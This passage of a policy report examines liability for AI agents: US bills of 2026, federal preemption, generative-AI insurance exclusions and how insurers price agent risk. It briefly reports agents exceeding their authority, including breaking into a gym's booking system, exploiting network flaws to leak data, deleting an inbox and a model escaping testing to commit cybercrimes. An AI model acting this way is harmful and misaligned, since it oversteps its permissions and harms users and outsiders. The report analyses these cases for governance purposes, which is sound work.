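A harder objection to answer is that strict liability can discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose a company's staff cause $20 million of harm a year, $8 million of it through carelessness, and an agent doing the same work would cause $12 million. If the company is liable for its staff under negligence but strictly liable for the agent, it pays $8 million with the staff and $12 million with the agent, so it has a reason to keep the staff even though they do more harm. Trout acknowledges the worry about safer technologies but notes that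 scholars are uncertain how serious it is. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making the company strictly liable for harm from the work whether people or an agent did it, but then they would no longer be charging for autonomy.

Some critics think developers shouldn't have to pay when someone else misuses their products. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability for AI in general, since criminals can misuse a chatbot as well as an agent. It is a much weaker objection to charging developers for autonomy, because an agent can do harm that nobody requested. In the Australian booking case, the user asked for a place in a class and the agent chose to break in. A law could hold developers strictly liable for such harm and still excuse them from paying for misuse.

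Strict liability covers residual harm as well as harm from negligence, and this is a better reason to prefer it than the one its supporters often emphasize, that negligence is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove what went wrong when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Haykel's presumption would deal with much of this problem without making a careful developer liable.

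### The federal bills of fall 2026

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Senators asked researchers and lawyers how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may give no clear answer. The day after the hearing, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

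According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes when each would be liable. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could do it. An operator would be liable only if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has raised the possibility of prison for executives.

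This would remove much of the difficulty the gym in the booking case faces under current law, because the gym would no longer have to show that anyone knew about the break-in. It might also avoid the rule against recovering purely economic losses, since the existing act already lets victims sue over the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in once it reaches $5,000 in a year. The user would probably owe nothing, because they had no idea the agent would hack anything. The developer's liability would depend on its safeguards, since any leading developer should know by now that its agents can hack.

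The words "should have known" would also prevent a developer from protecting itself by skipping safety tests that show what its agent can do. An operator could still protect itself by not finding out, because its liability requires actual knowledge.

Autonomy matters under this bill because the liability applies to AI agents. A system that only explained how to exploit the gym's software would apparently not be covered. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however autonomous its agent was, so the bill would give it no reason to replace that agent.

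Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin, is broader in both respects. It covers software that makes decisions or helps people make them, and developers could face strict liability as well as claims over defective design and missing warnings (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). The same law would apply to a non-agentic adviser as to an agent, so the adviser's developer would face less liability only if the adviser caused less harm.

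On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties, such as the customer who lost a place in the fitness class, to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would then pay for a larger share of that harm.

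How much the CLAIM Act could influence design depends on whether those third parties would still have to prove carelessness. If so, it would have much the same effect as the Hawley–Murphy bill.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a wider bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care alone would encourage safeguards, as negligence liability does. The power to block models could affect design more, because a developer could not keep selling a blocked agent by paying for the harm. But the government could also block a non-agentic system it considered dangerous.

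| Proposal | Standard of liability | Who is liable | Latest reported step | Does autonomy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers, actual knowledge for operators | Developers and operators | Announced 1 October | Yes, the bill targets agents |
| CLAIM Act | Easier claims for third parties | Developers | Discussion draft, 7 October | Yes, the draft targets harm by agents |
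| Senate draft | Duty of care | AI companies | Under negotiation, 14 September | Possibly, in deciding what care requires |

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Preemption and the White House

Under preemption, a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption could matter more than the wording of any new federal duty, because state courts have developed most American tort law. If the Senate draft's preemption covered state liability rules, a state could no longer adopt strict liability for AI developers or a safe harbor for passive systems. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, could also be overridden. A federal duty of care would then set both a minimum and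 a maximum for what developers owe.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would also create a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would override certain state AI rules but let states provide greater protection, and it may preserve general consumer-protection law. With these exceptions, the suits that California and LASST have brought against OpenAI would be more likely to survive than under a draft that overrode every state law as applied to AI.

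Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have also produced a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. If Congress passed that draft without Trahan's CLAIM Act, states could lose the chance to experiment with their own rules for agents during those years, and victims would gain no new federal claim.

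The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Its framework for AI legislation, as The Fulcrum summarizes it, calls for a single national standard and oversight by existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Under the framework, Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, and developers wouldn't be responsible when others misuse their tools. States could still enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's call for new rules as at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

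Without new rules, people harmed by agents would have to rely mainly on ordinary lawsuits and would mostly bear the remaining harm themselves.

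## Which AI agent losses do insurers refuse to cover?

A company that loses a lawsuit over its AI agent may bear little of the cost if an insurer pays. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI losses, so insurers could end up paying for losses they had never charged for. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude these losses. If they excluded losses caused by agents but still covered those caused by systems that only answer questions, companies would have a reason to prefer the question-answering systems.

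### How silent AI cover arose

Four common kinds of business insurance can cover harm from AI:

- General liability insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel.
- Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when mistakes in a company's services cost its clients money.
- Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against executives over how they ran the company.
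- Cyber insurance covers hacks and data breaches, including many of the company's own costs.

If a chatbot libels a competitor or a consultant's AI tool makes errors in a report, an existing policy may cover the claim because it doesn't mention AI. Lawyers call this silent AI cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers realized that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they hadn't priced in. They then added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

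More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, meaning that their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it benefits if companies think their existing cover is unreliable, but researchers from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI also worked on the report.

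Insurers have little information for pricing AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS, cites a survey at the Lloyd's insurance market in which insurers admitted that they often can't tell whether a customer uses AI. It also cites the reinsurance broker Lockton Re's finding that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Meanwhile, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

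Agents make the problem worse because it can be hard to find out afterwards what they did. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. The agent left little record of its actions, and it might have behaved differently on another day.

Insurers also worry that many companies depend on a few models, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) explains. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and very rarely more than $20 million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays $1 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the other years. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive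 a $1 billion loss in a single year.

### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability policies are based on. It published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers have been able to add them to policies since January 2026.

PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces all three generative AI exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies that insure products a company has sold and work it has finished.

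All three forms use the same definition of generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. A chatbot with no tools clearly fits. Scientist AI would probably fit too, because it learns from data and answers questions with probabilities. An agent built on a language model fits even if it caused harm by clicking something rather than by writing something, because the definition depends on what the system is able to do. The forms don't mention autonomy, permissions or human approval.

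Having a person check the AI's work doesn't restore insurance cover. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives the example of a chatbot's flawed structural calculation that leads to an accident. An engineer's approval of the calculation might shift the blame away from the chatbot's developer in court, but the insurer could still refuse to cover the engineer's employer.

Insurers may also be able to refuse a claim when AI played only a small part in the work. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate on a job, and that estimate contributes to a later claim.

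The CG 40 48 exclusion probably affects systems that generate text more than systems that take actions. A typical claim of the kind it excludes is the solar installer Wolf River Electric's suit against Google for at least $110 million. The suit, which does not involve an agent, alleges that Google's AI search summaries contained false statements about the company.

The exclusions also remove less coverage for software agents than their breadth suggests. Standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they wouldn't have paid for the online shop's deleted orders anyway. The exclusions matter more when an agent controls machinery or when someone acts on its advice in the physical world.

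It is less clear whether the generative AI exclusions also apply to other kinds of AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* contrasts generative AI with "regular" AI, which processes data and makes decisions. On that reading, an insurer might have to pay when a self-steering warehouse robot runs into someone, but not when a manager causes the same injury by following a chatbot's advice, so the more autonomous system would be better covered. But Cohen Seglias thinks CG 40 47 may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. A robot's decision to turn left could arguably count as a "response". No major court case had tested the exclusions by July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

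### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. (Fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefits.) It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by "any person or entity", which could include a supplier. CSIS points out that a plaintiff might trigger the exclusion merely by alleging that somebody used AI. The exclusion also applies to claims that a company failed to notice that material from someone else was made with AI, or that it had inadequate policies on using AI.

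Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) quotes the start of Berkley's definition of AI: "any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives". A company using Scientist AI probably couldn't avoid this definition by arguing that its system has no objectives, because accurate prediction is an objective in the ordinary sense. The wording also follows the OECD's widely used definition of AI, which lists predictions among an AI system's outputs.

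Other insurers have written their own exclusions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that is limited to generative AI the insured company itself uses, but that applies to claims "in any way involving" it.

| Exclusion | Policies | What it removes | Would it apply to a system that only answers? | Does autonomy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Yes | No |
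| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury | Yes | No |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury, property damage | Yes | No |
| Berkley's | Directors' and officers', professional, fiduciary | Any claim over the use or development of AI | Yes | No |

To keep its cover under these forms, a company has to do the work without AI. Replacing an agent with an AI that only gives advice doesn't preserve cover, though it may cause fewer losses for the company to bear.

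In the earlier comparison of three designs, that exception is worth $7 million a year. If a strictly liable developer's insurer had covered all the harm its product caused, at the same premium whichever product the developer sold, excluding all generative AI would cut the guarded agent's lead from $30 million to $23 million. If the insurer excluded only agents, the guarded agent would still lead by $18 million.

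### How many insurers use the exclusions?

The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. According to Rosanes, it searched state insurance filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Each record covers only one state, so an insurer that files in 40 states can account for at least 40 of them.

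Filings show which exclusions an insurer may use, but reveal little about how many policies contain them. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed exclusions by April, but this does not establish the headline's claim. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

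Reporting that doesn't depend on vendors also suggests that insurers have wide permission to exclude AI losses, but it leaves unclear how often they do so. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. These figures may miss some exclusions, because insurers that specialize in unusual risks generally don't have to file their wording with the states.

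The strongest claims about how widely insurers will adopt the ISO exclusions come from companies with a commercial interest. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for generative AI, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), written by the marketing chief of a cybersecurity company, cites unnamed "industry estimates" that a large majority of new commercial forms contain them.

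Wide adoption of AI exclusions is plausible, since about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies build on ISO forms, according to Cohen Seglias. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that customers who use AI everywhere won't want a policy that excludes it, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

### One data leak under three policies

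Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a loss that fits badly into existing policies. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

Suppose the company runs payrolls for other businesses and the leak costs it $2 million. It spends half on investigating the leak, notifying the people affected and settling their privacy claims. The other half goes to clients who couldn't pay their staff on time because the company had to shut down its systems.

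The company would try its cyber insurer first. Most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorized access, and the insurer could argue that none occurred because the company had given the agent access. The company could reply that the agent exceeded its permission when it exploited the flaw. The claim would be simpler if the policy also covered accidental disclosure of personal data, as many do.

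The company's professional liability insurer might pay for the late payrolls because they were a failure in the service the company sells. It would not matter that software caused the failure unless the policy had an exclusion like Berkley's, in which case the insurer would probably refuse the whole amount.

General liability insurance would not help much because nobody was hurt and no tangible property was damaged. The privacy claims might count as personal and advertising injury, but many general liability policies already exclude data breaches, and CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would give the insurer another reason to refuse the claims.

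| Policy | Costs it might cover | The insurer's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | $1 million | The agent had valid access |
| Professional liability | $1 million | An AI exclusion, if there is one |
| General liability | Little or nothing | No physical harm, and exclusions for data breaches or generative AI |

*Invented figures, ignoring deductibles and limits.*

Depending on the wording, the company could recover nearly all of the $2 million, half of it or nothing. The result may also depend on how the plaintiffs describe their complaint. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that insurers usually look at the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology behind it, and that each kind of insurer is narrowing its AI cover separately. The company can therefore buy every kind of policy and still have a loss that none of them covers.

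Suppose instead that an engineer at the payroll company had exposed the same data by following a chatbot's bad advice. The professional liability insurer could use Berkley's exclusion just as easily. The cyber insurer could point out that the engineer, like the agent, had valid access. But staff have leaked data by mistake for as long as cyber insurance has existed, and cover for accidental disclosure was designed largely for them. The company would probably have an easier claim than it would for the agent. This advantage would come from old definitions written without agents in mind, and the insurer could remove it by updating them.

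### Why cyber insurers are mostly keeping AI

In August 2026, Claims Journal reported that QBE, Beazley and MSIG were reviewing their policies, and that most cyber insurers were clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Its head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said customers want broad cyber policies to include AI, and that it was developing new cover. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June, according to CSIS.

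QBE's position doesn't clearly settle the payroll case, because it is debatable whether a leak by an agent with valid access is a conventional incident. It does make cyber insurance quite different from the other lines, where sweeping exclusions are spreading, according to Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*.

Competition is one likely reason insurers hesitate to exclude AI. Global cyber insurance rates fell by 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th consecutive quarterly fall, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). When rates are falling, an insurer that excludes AI can easily lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers may also hesitate because AI is hard to separate from other causes of loss. The broker Marsh made this argument in October, when its chief executive,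 John Doyle, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

Insurers may be growing more cautious. Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience told Claims Journal in October that many insurers had "tapped their brakes" since the Hugging Face attack and that she expected the AI wording in their policies to keep changing.

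Some insurers have discussed two narrower exclusions. One would apply to systemic events, in which a single model or platform causes losses at many companies. This exclusion wouldn't depend on autonomy either. It would apply if a popular medical chatbot gave thousands of clinics the same wrong dose, and it might apply if many companies used Scientist AI as a guardrail and it failed for all of them at once. A company could reduce its exposure by choosing a less popular model, even if that model acted autonomously.

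When an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify the loss as a non-cyber event and refuse to cover it. This comes closest to an exclusion for autonomy. Suppose a clothing shop's agent stays within its budget and orders 50,000 winter coats in May. The cyber insurer would refuse to pay, but it would also have refused if the shop's human buyer had ordered the coats. An exclusion limited to bad business decisions would treat agents and people the same, so it wouldn't give the shop much reason to replace the agent with a person.

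If insurers applied the same exclusion to data leaks, agents would be at a disadvantage to staff, whose accidental leaks would still be insured. The payroll company could keep its cover by having an engineer approve each change to its network. Insurers would have to decide how much approval is enough, for example when an engineer approves a plan and the agent then carries out 40 steps alone.

### Are companies limiting their agents?

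Little public evidence so far shows that companies have limited their agents for lack of insurance. CSIS expects a lack of coverage to slow AI adoption, and argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is the 2012 sanctions on Iranian oil, which kept tankers from getting the liability insurance that most major oil ports require.

AI exclusions are a weaker incentive than insurance requirements for tankers. A tanker without insurance can't unload, but a contractor whose policy excludes generative AI still has a valid policy to show customers. The contractor would lose work over the exclusion only if customers asked specifically about AI.

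The limited evidence suggests that companies would rather buy cover than give up AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10 percent more for explicit generative AI cover. Contractors also seem undeterred by the exclusions spreading through the kinds of policies they buy. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan that Rosanes cites, 38 percent reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025. Their most common uses were estimating costs and managing bids, though, so the survey shows little about autonomous agents.

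Companies may not have been affected by the exclusions yet. Doyle described AI claims as "very limited" so far, so few companies can have had one refused. Insurers also tend to add exclusions quietly when a policy is renewed, and an exclusion that a company hasn't noticed can't affect how it uses AI.

The clearest pressure on autonomy comes from insurers that still offer cover. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, as saying that some insurers have begun to look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logs of AI output. He couldn't confirm that such requirements were standard. A company can keep its agent and meet them by putting a person between the agent and the client.

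## How do insurers price AI agents, and does the price steer design?

A company whose ordinary policies exclude AI can buy standalone AI insurance, which specifically covers losses caused by AI. Sellers include the reinsurer Munich Re and startups such as Armilla, Corgi, Embroker and Mayflower Specialty. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Those premiums would favor less autonomous systems only if insurers charged more for greater autonomy.

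### What the new policies cover

Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes the company's product, aiSure, as a performance warranty that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or its outputs are discriminatory. This probably suits predictive systems better than agents, because an insurer can compare a prediction with what happened. It is harder to agree on an accuracy score for an agent that takes 40 different steps to repair a website.

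Cowbell, an American insurer, wrote its new policy with agents in mind. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027 and covers "AI Incidents". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), these include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output. Cowbell might cover the money lost if someone tricked the online shop's agent into paying fake invoices, the usage charges if the agent got stuck in a loop, and claims from people the agent harmed.

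Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that the company launched in October 2026 with $10 million in funding.

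The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tests agents before it insures them. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Applicants go through technical tests and a review of their operational and legal controls, according to a promotional newsletter, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. They renew their certification every year and repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. Makers of riskier systems have to fix problems before they can buy cover. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy based on the standard. Its certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

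Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC offers better terms to safer systems, so a developer could lower its premium by making its agent safer. But AIUC's roles could conflict. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the policies. AIUC reportedly isn't a licensed insurer. It keeps a commission on each premium, while a partner (Beazley has been named as one) issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC therefore earns more in the short run by certifying more agents, although its partners would presumably leave if those agents kept causing losses.

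### How to price a loss that has rarely happened

An underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, normally starts with past claims. The underwriter multiplies the chance of a claim by its likely cost to get the expected claims, then adds expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims, so a premium is roughly twice the expected claims.

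Without past claims, an underwriter can use tests to help estimate the chance of a loss. Suppose a software firm wants a $10 million limit for an agent that pays its suppliers. In tests, the agent sends money to a fraudster in 10 of 5,000 simulated attacks, or 0.2 percent. The underwriter guesses that the agent will face ten real attacks a year and that a loss would cost $5 million. The annual chance of a loss is then about 2 percent, and the expected claims are $100,000 a year. The underwriter charges a premium of $200,000, or 2 percent of the limit.

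The guess at how many real attacks the agent will face is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the agent faced 100 attacks a year instead of ten, expected claims would be about $1 million and the premium would be far too low. The test result is the most reliable number, but it can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

Underwriters have some advantages with AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that stress-testing a live AI system is cheap, unlike stress-testing a nuclear power plant, and that insurers already know roughly what an intellectual property lawsuit costs. Some claims data is also starting to appear. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, which Rosanes cites, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

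An underwriter can also base prices on those of similar kinds of insurance. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* encourages this approach by treating AI as multiplying familiar risks: a chatbot that leaks personal data is still a privacy incident, and bad advice from a model may still be a professional error. The rates in Trout give an idea of the range of prices.

| Type of cover | Typical annual rate, as a share of the limit | Cost of a $10 million limit |
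|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $30,000 to $300,000 |
| Catastrophic AI losses | 6% to 10% | $600,000 to $1 million |

*The catastrophic rate comes from Trout's conversations with insurers about limits of up to a few hundred million dollars. It is applied to $10 million here only for comparison.*

Some sellers skip testing and base their quotes on a few facts about the customer. Testudo, which covers generative AI, can give a quote within an hour based on the customer's type of business, its model provider and what it uses the model for, according to S&P Global. Such a quote might be different for an agent that makes payments than for a chatbot that answers questions, but it is unlikely to depend on whether anyone checks the payments.

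Competition also affects the price. Trout explains that insurers usually charge extra for a new risk because they are unsure about it, but may also underprice it to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. They often start with low coverage limits and see what happens. An insurer may therefore charge a low premium for an agent only because it wants to enter the market.

### Does autonomy raise the premium?

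As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any insurer charges more for greater autonomy or makes human approval of an agent's actions a standard condition of cover.

A few sources hint that some insurers consider an agent's autonomy. Agent Insured, a marketing site, lists autonomy among the four main influences on the price of cover for agents, along with the scope of deployment, certification and the customer's industry. Mark Lynd, a technology blogger, describes new policy terms for money transfers that an agent authorizes without documented human verification, and lower limits for losses caused by agents. Terms like these would directly discourage autonomy, but neither site is strong evidence that insurers use them. Andrews says some insurers look for human review, but it doesn't appear to be a standard requirement.

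Underwriters may well ask about autonomy in private. Insurers seldom publish how they price unusual risks, and it would be odd to insure an agent that moves money without asking how much it can move. AIUC's tests should also detect some of the risk that comes with autonomy, since an agent with more tools has more ways to fail. But AIUC would then be charging for the failures rather than the autonomy, and an agent that tests well could get better terms than an error-prone chatbot.

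Cowbell's policy lists acting without required approval among the incidents it covers, so an agent's autonomy can itself be a reason to buy insurance. A company whose agent ignores an approval rule may be able to claim for the resulting loss. This gives companies a reason to write approval rules down, but less reason to make sure the rules work. A company that never required approval would have to show that the agent did something else the policy covers.

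### The premium compared with the cost of a person

Suppose the software firm is considering whether to have a person approve every action its payment agent takes. The firm's insurance policy has a $10 million limit and costs $200,000 a year, and hiring enough staff for the approvals would cost $400,000.

| What the firm does | Premium | Cost of approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent work alone | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
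| Approves every action, at half the premium | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Approves every action, with a free policy | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Approves only large payments, at three-quarters of the premium | $150,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |

*Invented figures, per year.*

Even a free policy would save the firm only half of what supervisory staff would cost, so the premium alone doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy. To change the firm's decision, the insurer would have to charge at least $400,000 more for an unsupervised agent than for a supervised one, or 4 percent of the policy limit. The insurer could hardly justify that difference, because it expects the unsupervised agent to cause only $100,000 of claims a year.

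In the last row, staff approve only large payments. This costs little and prevents many of the worst losses, so a modest premium discount more than covers the cost. The agent still does nearly all of its work alone. Replacing it with a system that only gives advice would cost even more than having staff approve every action, because they would have to do the work as well as check it.

The firm also bears losses that its insurer doesn't cover, such as the deductible, anything above the limit, and business lost after an accident. Approval would be worth paying for if it prevented enough of these losses. But insurance weakens the incentive to pay for approval, because it covers some of what the firm would otherwise lose.

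An insurer has more influence when it refuses to cover an agent unless a person approves its actions. Suppose the firm needs insurance to win a contract that would earn it $1 million. If every insurer required approval, the firm would pay the $400,000 that approval costs. But if one insurer covered the unsupervised agent at twice the normal premium, the firm would pay $400,000 in total, less than the $500,000 for approval and a discounted policy. Insurers can therefore impose an expensive condition only if nearly all of them agree on it or the law requires it.

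Standalone cover may also lead companies to use more agents. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist wants insurance to be a third way between regulation and voluntary promises. But AIUC also promotes its cover as a way to speed up adoption, and Fortune (2025) described it as giving businesses a reason to adopt agents before their competitors do. A cautious business that would otherwise keep using a chatbot might buy an agent once somebody has tested and insured it.

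### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurers have other ways to influence customers besides price. CSIS calls insurance the most important "de facto regulator" of AI deployment in the United States, but criticizes insurers for regulating it by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* similarly recommends that insurers review customers' testing and safeguards, and possibly offer lower premiums for good practices.

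Trout models when insurance would reduce harm. In an ideal world, every company would take every precaution that is worth its cost. Real companies take less care, partly because they underinvest in safety research, as Weil described. Competition for customers also rewards early release, and young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurance adds moral hazard, which makes companies even less careful, but insurers also try to prevent losses by inspecting customers, requiring precautions, charging more for bad risks and funding safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

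Suppose a company's care is measured on a scale where 100 is ideal. Distortions reduce it to 60, and the moral hazard from buying insurance reduces it to 45. If the insurer's efforts add 30 points, the company ends up at 75, and insurance has made it safer. If they add only 10, it ends up at 55 and would have been safer without insurance. A company already at 100 has nothing to gain, so the case for regulation by insurance depends on companies being too careless without it.

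The evidence Trout cites is mixed. In one American study, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and those who agreed became 30 percent safer still. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful.

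Trout expects a similar pattern with AI. Developers already lose customers over everyday mistakes, so insurance adds less incentive to prevent them. Developers have much weaker incentives to prevent rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because the victims aren't customers and it is easy to ignore something that has never happened. One example Trout gave in 2025 is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face attack the following year was quite similar, although nobody has established that it caused the $100 million or more of damage that Trout counts as catastrophic.

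If Trout is right, today's standalone policies are concentrated where insurance does the least good. Most cover everyday mistakes, and their limits reach only about $50 million. Insurers told Trout they pay far more attention to a policy once its limit passes about $100 million.

### The case for an insurance mandate

Trout doesn't expect insurers to cover AI catastrophes voluntarily. They might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at very high rates, but probably not much more than $500 million. Trout therefore wants a law requiring a few leading developers to each buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude.

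The developers couldn't use a "pure captive", an insurance company that insures only the business that owns it. Large technology companies already have captives, which would otherwise let them meet the requirement without anyone independent checking the risk.

Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would spread their attention over many small risks and exclude the largest ones where they could. They would mostly wait for claims instead of studying how a disaster might happen.

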